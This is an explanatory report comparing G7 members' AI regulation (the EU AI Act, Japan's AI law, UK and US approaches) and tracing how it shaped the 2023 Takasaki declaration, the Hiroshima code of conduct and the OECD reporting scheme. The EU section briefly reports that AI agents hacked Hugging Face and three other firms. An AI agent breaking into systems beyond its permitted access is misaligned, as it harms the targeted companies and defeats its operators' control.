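# How differing approaches to AI regulation shaped the G7 digital ministers' declarations

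## How G7 members regulate AI and how their ministers agree on a text

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Heads of government meet once a year, and ministers meet separately by subject. Since 2023, the ministers for digital affairs and technology, or G7 digital ministers, have issued joint texts on artificial intelligence. Over the same period, their governments have regulated AI in different ways. The EU adopted binding rules, which place legal duties on developers or users of AI that a public authority can enforce with penalties. Others relied mainly on soft law, meaning guidelines, principles and codes that set out expected conduct but carry no legal penalties.

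The joint texts use two terms that a government with a statute and a government with a set of guidelines can both accept. "Risk-based" rules match precautions to the risk an AI system poses, and may or may not be binding. "Interoperability" of governance frameworks means that different national rules work together, for instance through shared definitions or reports, without becoming identical.

### How the ministers arrive at a text

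No treaty founded the G7. It has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). One of the seven countries holds the presidency each calendar year: Japan in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The presiding country sets the priorities and organises the ministers' meetings, as the German Federal Ministry of Health explains in *The Group of Seven*. France ran seven ministerial tracks in 2026, one of them digital, and planned almost 60 working groups.

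Officials from the country holding the G7 presidency draft the digital ministers' text and send it to the other delegations. Officials then negotiate amendments, and the ministers adopt the result when they meet. Texts for the leaders' summit go through the sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, who together with ministers "hammer out policy initiatives" beforehand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Drafting gives the presidency an advantage because the others have to argue against existing wording. But the G7 works by consensus, so a single government can insist on removing a sentence or accept it only with a qualifier. If the members cannot agree, the presidency can still publish a chair's statement, a summary in its own name that does not commit the others.

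A declaration that all members adopt commits them politically but not legally. No parliament ratifies it, no court can enforce it, and a government that disregards it risks little beyond its partners' displeasure. This presumably makes agreement easier, because ministers can accept a general phrase that each interprets to fit domestic policy, and nobody will have to rule on which interpretation is correct. The talks are private, and the published text shows the wording that every government could accept, but seldom who wanted it or what was dropped. Evidence on those points has to come from leaks, press reports and participants' recollections.

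The EU takes part in the G7 but is not one of its seven members. According to EUbusiness, a news service on EU affairs, the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, first attended a summit in London in 1977, but only for subjects within the Commission's exclusive powers. The president has joined all summit discussions since 1981. The EU never holds the G7 presidency. At digital ministers' meetings, the Commission represents the EU alongside ministers from France, Germany and Italy, who speak for their own governments.

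An EU regulation applies directly in France, Germany and Italy. Since 2024, four of the eight delegations have therefore negotiated under the same AI law, and the Commission enforces part of it. This gives the EU no extra votes, because the ministers decide by consensus and Japan or the United States can block a sentence alone. It more likely limits what the EU side can concede. The Commission would find it awkward to endorse a text that treats as optional something EU law makes compulsory, whereas a government whose policy rests on guidance can change the guidance. This is an inference from the legal position, and no delegate is on record as saying it.

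### The European Union's binding law

In mid-2023, the EU and Canada favoured comprehensive, binding rules, while Japan, the UK and the United States preferred sector-by-sector guidance, according to *The Path to Trustworthy AI* by Hiroki Habuka of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Several of these positions have since shifted.

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores credit, will need risk assessments, good data, activity logs and human oversight before they reach the market. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules. Spam filters, video games and most other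 systems face no new rules. The European Commission argues that the Act is needed because existing law leaves gaps. For example, if nobody can find out why a system turned down a job applicant, it is hard to tell whether the applicant was treated unfairly. The EU also feared that its member states would split the single market by each passing their own AI laws.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. All their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission explained in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and address dangers such as cyber offence, loss of control and help with chemical or biological weapons.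 The law presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), a threshold the Commission is reviewing.

A company that engages in a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under Article 99 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. For providers of general-purpose models, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's published text of *Article 101*. These providers' duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. By early December 2026, it was assessing replies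 from OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the Act's high-risk duties. According to its preamble, technical standards and preparations by national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The duties now apply to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products such as toys and medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The law firm Cooley notes that the amendment also tightened the Act in one respect, by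 banning apps that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

### Japan's guidance, and the turn towards penalties

Japan began with voluntary guidance, the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024 for companies that develop, provide or use AI. The country seemed to be heading for stricter rules at the time. The governing Liberal Democratic Party in February 2024, and the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team in May, recommended new regulation for large foundation models, the broadly trained models on which other applications are built. A government study group abandoned the idea in February 2025, as Habuka recounts in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*. The group preferred existing sector laws and voluntary measures, on the principle that law should be neutral between technologies, and held that any later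 rules should be based on actual risks rather than model size. Habuka also attributes the change to the loosening of regulation under President Trump and to the October 2024 general election, in which the governing party lost its majority.

Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law in May 2025. The Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* justified the law by saying that Japan was lagging in AI and that many citizens were worried about the technology. It set the aim of making Japan the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI. Under Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), businesses "must cooperate" with government measures (Article 7), and the state may study cases of harm and respond with guidance and advice (Article 16). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion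 Act* classes it as an "innovation-first" law that moves beyond soft law. It does so in form, because the duty to cooperate is a legal one, but the Act contains no penalties for companies that ignore it.

Article 13 directs the Japanese government to write guidelines in keeping with international norms, and Article 17 commits Japan to help shape those norms. A text agreed at the G7, even a voluntary one, can therefore go directly into Japanese guidance without a new statute. This gives Japan a greater practical interest in such texts than a government with detailed legislation of its own has.

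Japan may soon move closer to the EU's approach. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would require providers of advanced AI to take measures against cyberattacks and would introduce penalties, Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026). According to *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, an earlier draft penalised only companies that defied reporting duties or government orders, and it covered foreign firms too. The government has not yet submitted the bill to parliament.

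### The United Kingdom's reliance on existing regulators

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators, such as those for data protection, competition, medicines and financial services, apply five principles within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the possibility of redress. It proposed no AI statute and no new regulator. Ministers argued that rigid legislation could hold back innovation and would quickly become outdated, and that regulators who know a sector can better judge what AI does in it. In November 2023 the government added an AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, to test the most capable models. It tests them by agreement with the developers and cannot block a release. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised requirements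 for developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The magazine Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles settled before a dedicated British law.

### The United States' executive order and Canada's failed bill

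In the United States, Congress had passed no general AI law when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies, on 30 October 2023. Biden's stated reason was that the country could not enjoy the benefits of AI without containing its dangers. Most of the order directed agencies to write guidance, study risks or manage their own use of AI, but one part applied to private companies. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) from theft, and the results of safety tests. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president obtain information from industry for national defence. The requirement provisionally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times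 the EU's later threshold for systemic risk, with a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order therefore fits neither of the usual labels. The reporting duty was more than a request, because wilfully refusing to supply information under the Defense Production Act is an offence. But a developer could report alarming test results and still release the model, because the order set no safety standard for private models. The order also had no AI statute behind it, so the next president could cancel it without Congress, as Trump did in January 2025.

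Canada's government proposed enforceable duties for "high-impact" AI systems in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill it introduced in June 2022. The bill died in January 2025, when Parliament was prorogued before passing it.

### France, Germany and Italy against binding rules, November 2023

The EU was itself divided over AI regulation. In November 2023, as the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states' governments, which meet in the Council of the EU, negotiated the final text of the AI Act, the three EU countries in the G7 were resisting part of it. The open question was how to treat foundation models. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU politics, reported in *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023) that it had seen an informal paper in which the three governments asked for codes of conduct instead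 of prescriptive duties. They wanted no sanctions at first, with penalties introduced only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper study of what had gone wrong.

The three called this "mandatory self-regulation". Developers would have had to publish information about their safety tests, but would at first have faced no penalty for withholding it, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*. In a passage quoted by TechInformed, the governments argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", so the law should regulate uses, not the underlying models. Japan's study group took a similar view in 2025. Commercial interests also played a part. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the change of course to pressure from domestic AI companies, and France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha both had foundation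 models to protect.

A Parliament staff member told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the three governments could form a blocking minority in the Council. EU voting rules require at least four countries to block a law, so they would have needed one more, but this would not have been difficult given their combined population. The Commission responded with a compromise that kept stricter rules for more powerful models but weakened the regulation overall.

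This happened within weeks of 30 October 2023, when the G7 published its voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. France, Germany and Italy sought EU rules close to what they had just accepted in the G7, although no public account shows whether their delegations argued the same way in both places. The deal that EU negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding duties for general-purpose models. Ministers from the three countries have since attended G7 meetings under a law that their governments had tried to soften.

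## The Takasaki declaration of April 2023: risk-based policies and interoperable frameworks

The digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April 2023. ChatGPT had been released five months earlier, and no G7 member had a general AI law in force. Italy had taken ChatGPT offline in March over a possible breach of data protection rules and lifted the ban on 28 April, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. On 27 April, EU lawmakers had reached a preliminary deal on a new draft of the AI Act.

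The G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) has 59 numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs 39 to 48 deal with AI, and the last of the five annexes is an AI action plan. Apart from a few remarks by ministers, the delegations left little on record about how they understood the wording, so each government's reading must mostly be inferred from its domestic policy.

### Policy instruments that "may vary"

In paragraph 43, the ministers stressed the importance of interoperability but recognised that approaches and policy instruments for achieving "the common vision and goal of trustworthy AI may vary across G7 members". The goal is common, and only the means may differ. Habuka's commentary on the declaration for CSIS quotes only the end of the sentence, which makes the goal itself appear to vary.

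The EU could take the clause as confirmation that its partners accepted a statute as a legitimate means, while Japan, the UK and the United States could take it to mean that nobody expected them to pass one. The clause commits none of them to anything, and each can cite it if another member complains about its policy. The word "may" slightly understates the differences between the members' plans, which already existed, although the AI Act and Canada's bill were still only proposals in April 2023.

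Paragraph 46 justifies the differences on the grounds that policies and regulations should fit the "context of application", including its geographic, sectoral and ethical aspects. The UK could read "sectoral" as covering its own approach, proposed a month earlier, of leaving AI to each sector's regulators.

### Two senses of "risk-based"

In paragraph 45, the ministers asked for "risk-based and forward-looking" policies and regulations to limit the risks of AI while keeping an "open and enabling environment" for those who develop and use it. The Jakarta Post's *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023) mentions only regulation in its headline, but the word "policies" mattered to governments that were planning guidance instead of regulation.

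The EU legislature sorts uses of AI into risk tiers in advance, and a company's duties depend on the tier its product falls into. A developer of unusually fair recruitment software still has to meet the high-risk requirements.

Under the AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, each organisation estimates how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how serious the harm would be, then decides what to do. An employer could test recruitment software, find a small risk of discrimination and settle for a yearly check. The framework is voluntary, is "not a compliance mechanism" and helps organisations determine "their acceptable levels of risk", according to the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), a plan from the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, the forum in which Brussels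 and Washington coordinated technology policy.

The EU's AI Act and NIST's framework are compatible up to a point. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management process, so a company that has followed NIST's framework has already done some of the work. Both approaches are called "risk-based", but they differ over who decides how much risk is tolerable and what happens to a company that judges it badly. The EU gives the decision to lawmakers and regulators, who can impose fines. Under NIST's framework the company decides, and it can be penalised only under some other law, such as a ban on discrimination.

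Habuka warned policymakers about the term for this reason, and suggested that its common meaning may be little more than that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. That seems right, although even under this principle a government could hardly call a law risk-based if it placed identical duties on a spam filter and a medical device. The sentence sets no threshold or deadline, however, and does not oblige any government to regulate.

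Both Japan and the EU could present the declaration as support for their approach. Before the talks, Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan hoped for "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, told Reuters that the conclusions showed "we are definitely not alone in this", and expected political agreement on the AI Act within the year. Japan got the word "agile" into the declaration, but in paragraph 34, on emerging technologies in general, rather than in the AI section. *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation*, a CSIS paper by Habuka published before the meeting, had already used the term "risk-based" for Japan's non-binding guidelines, so its inclusion in the declaration was not a Japanese concession.

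The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, took a position between the two. He rejected a pause in AI development, wanted innovation to continue within guardrails set by democracies, and said France would provide some exceptions for small developers under the EU law. The Reuters dispatch quotes no British, Canadian or American minister.

### Regulatory and non-regulatory tools

Paragraph 43 also introduces a category of "tools for trustworthy AI". The ministers listed frameworks first, whether or not they are regulatory, followed by standards and then by methods of assurance (audits, tests and other ways of checking a system). Such a broad category is useful in a negotiation because the EU could see its law at the head of the list, and the other governments could see their guidelines there on equal terms. The ministers wrote only that such tools "can promote" trustworthiness, which does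 not oblige anyone to adopt one.

The ministers went slightly further on standards, which specify, for example, how to measure a system's error rate. They encouraged governments and companies to develop and adopt international standards through "private sector-led" processes. This suited the United States, where industry leads standard-setting, but the ministers had already endorsed private sector-led standards in 2022.

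In the EU, standards can also have legal force. A company that follows a European standard written for the AI Act and officially recognised by the Commission is presumed to comply with the law. Habuka pointed out that the G7 texts do not address this link between standards and regulation. A firm could meet an international standard and still fall short of a particular country's requirements.

### Interoperability between governance frameworks

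The ministers stressed "the importance of international discussions on AI governance and interoperability between AI governance frameworks". The wording leaves unclear whether they were stressing the importance of interoperability itself or only of discussing it. Japan's Cabinet Office took the first, stronger meaning in its Japanese summary.

Before the meeting, Habuka had explained that interoperability might in practice mean that a certificate or impact assessment required by one country would also count in another, so a company would not have to repeat the work. Habuka thought it was too early to discuss details because governments had not yet adopted their AI rules.

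Interoperability appealed to Japan and the United States because their companies might be able to reuse assessments made at home when selling in Europe. The EU could welcome it as a way for foreign companies to prepare for its law without any change to the law itself. These hopes conflict when someone has to decide whether a voluntary Japanese or American assessment satisfies a European legal duty, and the declaration contains no procedure for deciding. The only specific commitment on interoperability is to support work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, to map the similarities and differences between frameworks.

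### Earlier texts: the OECD Principles and the EU-US roadmap

The ministers presented their AI section as a continuation of the OECD AI Principles, which grew partly out of a discussion that Japan started at the G7 in 2016. Some of the section's vocabulary comes from those principles. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains them, refers to "trustworthy AI", benefits for "people and the planet" and an "enabling policy environment".

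The declaration's first central term, "risk-based", does not appear in the OECD's 2019 text. The nearest provision says that those who develop or operate AI should apply "a systematic risk management approach". This is closer to NIST's process than to the EU's tiers, and it concerns how organisations act, not how laws are designed. The second term, "interoperable", does appear, but there the OECD asked governments to promote technical standards for interoperable AI, not interoperable rules. The OECD added a call for "interoperable governance and policy environments" only in May 2024, a year after Takasaki, so any influence on this point would have run from the G7 to the OECD.

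The EU-US roadmap of December 2022 is a closer precedent. According to the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council, both sides were already "pursuing risk-based approaches", such as the EU's draft AI Act and NIST's draft framework in the US. The roadmap is more explicit than the Takasaki text about the differences, acknowledging that the two sides may disagree about who should be responsible for assessing risk, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. It then turns to shared definitions, standards and tests, and says that a joint collection of measurement tools would not "constrain or prejudge" either side's regulation. The Takasaki paragraphs have much the same structure, with a shared label, an acknowledgement of difference and a technical programme. But the roadmap applies "interoperable" to definitions, tests and risk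 management, not to whole governance frameworks.

Japanese experts may have influenced that extension. In March 2023, *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination*, from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, advised the G7 that the interoperability of "organizational management frameworks" was an important issue. It also recommended respecting the institutional, social and cultural context in which people use AI, in terms close to those of paragraph 46. Japan led the drafting as G7 president, so the advice could have reached the drafters, but no published document shows that they used it.

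The ministers wrote that they "reassert" the need for risk-based policies, as if they had agreed on it before, but their previous declaration, the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2022), mentions AI only once, as a priority for the coming Japanese presidency. They may have been referring to the roadmap, but Japan, the UK and Canada were not parties to it.

### The Annex 5 action plan

The ministers attached an action plan for promoting "global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI", which the G7 (2023) published as Annex 5. Its wording is firmest in the part on technical standards, where the members "resolve" to make companies and others aware of international work on standards, help them take part in it, and encourage them to adopt the results.

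A shared standard can connect different legal systems without changing them. If an international body agreed on a test for bias in recruitment software, the EU could require companies to pass it, Japan could recommend it in guidelines, and an American company could publish its score voluntarily. The three results would be comparable, although only the European one would have legal consequences. Connecting the systems in this way is probably the most the plan could have achieved.

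The wording on the other items is weaker. The ministers say they will "endeavor to promote dialogue" through a workshop or roundtable on risk assessment, auditing and "potential certification schemes". Certification, the item closest to Habuka's idea of assessments that count across borders, is a topic for discussion. The ministers "welcome" collaboration on shared metrics with the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI, an international expert initiative. They also hope to help developing countries apply the OECD Principles. The plan has no dates, budget or requirement to report on progress.

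Press coverage made the declaration sound more ambitious. The Spokesman-Review's *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, 'responsible AI'*, a report from Japan, described the plan's aim as "aligning international standards for technology and risk assessment". The communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, was more cautious in the same report. He said the ministers had recognised both the need to encourage AI and "the need to establish appropriate rules", but did not say whose rules those would be.

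### Disagreement over AI, or a habit of the G7

The drafts had gone further than the final declaration. On 19 April, The Japan Times (2023) reported that the ministers were preparing an action plan on AI governance. A day later, the Japanese daily Yomiuri Shimbun described a draft in which the members aimed for "coherent governance" with shared criteria for evaluating AI (Asia News Network, *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI*, 2023).

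After the meeting, the Yomiuri reported through Asia News Network (2023) that negotiators had considered a phrase on assessing AI models under common standards but left it out. According to its sources, Europe "strongly resisted" the aim of consistent rules, and the EU wanted to call intergovernmental talks on AI rules a "long-term goal". Japan then took the initiative to put "interoperability" into the declaration.

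Common rules would have needed the consent of Tokyo and Washington while the EU was still negotiating a stricter law of its own, which may explain why the EU opposed them. The Yomiuri gave a similar explanation, but presented it as a belief about European motives and did not attribute it to a European official. The whole account comes from unnamed sources in one newspaper and flatters the Japanese hosts, but the final text is consistent with it. The ministers kept a reference to the "comparable assessment and evaluation" of AI systems, which is weaker than assessment under common standards.

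Still, the negotiators had an earlier compromise to draw on. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared, the ministers had recognised "our varied approaches to data governance" and promised to look for common elements in their rules "to foster future interoperability". They repeated both phrases in paragraphs 9 and 10 of the Takasaki declaration, on cross-border data flows. In the AI section, they likewise acknowledged that their rules differed and promised to connect them.

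The G7's earlier practice does not fully explain the wording, because the declaration's paragraphs on digital competition use neither phrase. The data formula also reflects a real disagreement. The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries whose protection it considers inadequate, whereas the United States has no general federal privacy law. The digital minister, Taro Kono, said in *April 30th Press Conference* that the focus of data policy "naturally differs from country to country" and thanked the officials who had worked through the night on the negotiations. On the available evidence, the G7 probably dropped the language on consistent rules because its members disagreed over AI, and replaced it with wording it had used before.

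The ministers used similar wording on data and AI but made a larger commitment on data. They endorsed a new body to work on data flows, the Institutional Arrangement for Partnership, which Kono said would have a permanent secretariat, but agreed only to try to hold a workshop on AI. The data talks had started much earlier, with a G20 declaration in 2019, a G7 roadmap in 2021 and an action plan in 2022, whereas the AI action plan was the digital ministers' first.

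## The 2023 code of conduct and the dispute over monitoring companies

In May 2023, three weeks after the Takasaki meeting, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and asked their ministers to work together on generative AI, an effort that became the Hiroshima AI Process. At the end of the month, American and European officials in the Trade and Technology Council announced that they would draft a code of conduct for AI developers and propose it to the G7. Schildkraut and Millar (2024), lawyers at Arnold & Porter, wrote in *The Illusion of International Consensus* that the EU reportedly wanted the code to track the AI Act, and that the United States resisted.

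The United States had its own model. In July 2023 the White House announced safety commitments from seven leading AI developers, and eight more companies signed up two months later. The commitments were voluntary, but Schildkraut and Millar pointed out that a company might still face legal consequences for breaking a public promise. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, can punish deceptive business practices and has sanctioned companies that ignored their own privacy policies.

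### From ten draft principles to eleven actions

The digital ministers met online on 7 September 2023. In their statement (G7, 2023), they called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and listed ten principles it might contain, from safety measures before release to watermarks that identify AI-generated content. Each jurisdiction could choose its own instruments, "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments", or combine them. Both the EU's and the American plans fitted that description. The ministers did not mention monitoring.

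By the end of October the ten principles had become eleven actions. The eleventh covered intellectual property and data protection, which in September the ministers had left for further discussion. Negotiators also added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information. They loosened other provisions, asking developers to watermark content only "where technically feasible" and changing "alignment with" recognised technical standards to the adoption of standards "where appropriate". No public account shows which government asked for which change.

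### The reported dispute

In October 2023, while the G7 members were still negotiating the code, Deutsch and Nardelli reported in the Bloomberg article *G-7 plans to ask AI companies to agree to watermarks, audits* that the members were divided over whether anyone should monitor companies' progress. They had seen a draft and spoken to people familiar with the talks, who said the EU wanted a mechanism to check compliance and publicly name companies that broke the code, while the United States opposed any oversight. The US government was also urging the other members to adopt the commitments it had obtained from companies in July.

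This is the most detailed account of the dispute, but it relies on unnamed sources. It does not give the positions of Japan, the UK or Canada, or distinguish between the European Commission and the three EU countries in the G7. A few weeks later, France, Germany and Italy were asking for the EU's own law to use codes without initial sanctions, so the demand for compliance checks may have come mainly from the Commission.

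The Biden administration may have objected more to foreign oversight than to oversight itself. It was itself about to order developers of the largest models to report their test results to the US government. The EU's proposal could have let foreign officials publicly judge the companies, many of which were American. No American official has confirmed this explanation.

The German news service Table.Media, citing government circles, reported in *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023) that the members agreed while Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate AI policy. It did not report how they had settled the monitoring question.

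### What the final wording settled

The G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the executive order. The code's introduction describes it as "voluntary guidance". In an accompanying statement, the G7 leaders called on developers to commit to applying it (G7, 2023).

Under the code, organisations should follow the eleven actions "in line with a risk-based approach". The ministers had applied that term to policies and regulations at Takasaki, but the code applies it to the conduct of companies. Developers decide which precautions their systems need, much as they do under NIST's framework. The G7 set no risk tiers or computing threshold, and described "advanced AI systems" only as the most advanced ones, including foundation models and generative AI.

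Under the code, governments also "may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions in different ways". The EU could make an action a legal duty and the United States could leave it as a promise without either departing from the code.

The members committed only to "develop proposals" for introducing "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable", and nobody received the power to inspect companies or publicly name them. The next sentence is weaker still, referring to "effective monitoring mechanisms, which we may explore to develop". The EU could point to the word "monitoring", while the United States had accepted no actual oversight. If Bloomberg's account is right, the negotiators postponed the dispute instead of resolving it.

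The drafters may also have taken some of the code's language from the American commitments, which were company pledges. In several places the code has organisations "commit" to doing things, which is strange in a document that governments wrote and no company had yet signed. Inflection AI, a US developer that had joined the White House commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments and extended them beyond the United States.

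European officials described the code as a companion to legislation. It would "complement, at international level, the legally binding rules" of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). Foo (2023) reported for Reuters that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, had called a code of conduct a bridge until regulation was in place. The code's wording partly supports this view, since organisations are asked to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". But "governance" could equally mean more guidance, so a government that did not intend to legislate could also sign.

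On 1 December 2023 the digital ministers endorsed a Comprehensive Policy Framework, which combined the code with principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI, an OECD report on the risks, and joint projects. In the accompanying statement from the G7 (2023), they again promised monitoring proposals and repeated the Takasaki sentence saying that policy instruments "may vary". They also planned a website listing organisations that commit to the code. The EU had reportedly wanted to publish the names of companies that broke it.

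### Testing a powerful model before release

Under the code's first action, a company that has trained a very capable model should test it in a secure environment at several stages, especially before release. Its own staff and independent outsiders should both take part, and their methods should include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a system. The list of risks to examine begins with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon. Under the third action, the company should publish the red-teaming results.

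The EU turned similar expectations into law, which the think tank interface (2025) described as the first binding requirements of their kind in the world. Schildkraut and Millar explained that the US order required test results before public release. For Japan and the UK, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) cites voluntary documents: Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which incorporate the Hiroshima principles for advanced systems, and the British government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*.

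| Rules | Testing before release | Consequence of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code | Internal and independent external tests, with published results | No penalty |
| EU AI Act | Evaluation of models with systemic risk, and steps to reduce that risk | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; possible restrictions on the EU market |
| US order of 2023, cancelled in January 2025 | Safety test results sent to the government before release | Possible prosecution for wilfully withholding information |
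| Japan | Hiroshima principles, through voluntary guidelines | No penalty; the government may give guidance or advice |
| UK | Voluntary safety guidance; government testing by agreement with the developer | No penalty |

A company that tests its model thoroughly could use much of the same evidence under all five. They differ when a company skips the tests or dislikes the results. Of the rules in the table that are still in force, only the EU's let a regulator fine a company for failing to test.

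If the tests showed that the model helped with weapons, the US order would not have prevented its release. The code's wording is stricter, since organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". But the code does not define a substantial risk and leaves that judgement to the developer, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission make its own judgement.

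### How monitoring became self-reporting

Italy took over the G7 presidency in 2024, and the ministers met in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March, just after the European Parliament passed the AI Act. In their declaration, they looked forward to developing mechanisms "to monitor the application of the Code of Conduct" by organisations that commit to it voluntarily. An annex, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, gave the purposes of this monitoring as accountability and finding out how effective the code was.

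This was firmer than "may explore", but only developers that signed up to the code would be monitored. Despite the firmer wording, the UK government wrote in its summary of the declaration only that members would "explore" such mechanisms.

The G7 asked the OECD to design a monitoring mechanism. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire in the summer of 2024, according to the Italian presidency's account in the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included AI developers, research institutes and auditing firms, but none came from France or Italy.

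When the ministers met again in Cernobbio in October 2024, their statement, the G7's *Ministerial Meeting on Technology and Digital* (2024), referred to a "reporting framework" and a "brand" for participating organisations but did not use the word "monitoring". The omission is weak evidence of what the governments had agreed to, because the Italian presidency's account of the pilot, published the same day, still described the reports as a way of monitoring the code's application. The rules of the scheme are better evidence.

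The OECD launched the framework on 7 February 2025. Organisations fill in a questionnaire on how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires each participant to answer every question, declare that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and report again every year. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, the form is complete and the links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". Including an organisation on the public list does not mean that the OECD endorses it or certifies that it complies with the code.

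The OECD can, however, remove an organisation from the list if it gave inaccurate information or acted in a way that was "not in line with its submission". This is the closest the scheme comes to the EU's reported demand, but it still falls far short, because the OECD would compare a company's conduct with the company's own submission, not with the code. A developer that truthfully reported doing very little testing could meet all the reporting rules. The OECD also does not verify the answers, so someone else, such as a journalist or a former employee, would probably have to discover a false one.

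Reporting may still change how companies behave, because researchers, customers and journalists can compare the published answers and more easily expose false statements. But each company decides whether to take part and what to disclose. On the points that Bloomberg reported, the outcome is much closer to the American position than to the European one.

### Who reports

*How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (OECD, 2025), published at the launch, names 13 companies that had promised to report. Six were American, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, seven were Japanese, and none was European. European companies may have had less reason to volunteer while preparing for binding duties at home, although several of the American companies also faced those duties.

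Nineteen organisations published the first batch of reports in April 2025, according to the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. The first round eventually produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. A revised version of the framework followed in May 2026, and 31 organisations had published reports under it by 2 October. Seven were Japanese, the same number as in the first batch, according to Japanese government figures reported by 春夏冬 (2026) in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*.

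Participation grew more slowly than the rise from 19 to 31 suggests. The fairer comparison is with the 25 reports from the whole first round. The OECD (2026) also opened the revised questionnaire to a wider group by redesigning it to suit small firms and organisations that use AI without developing models. More than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it by the end of May, including OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic, which had both made pledges in 2025, were not on the new list. The higher total therefore does not show that more developers of powerful models are reporting.

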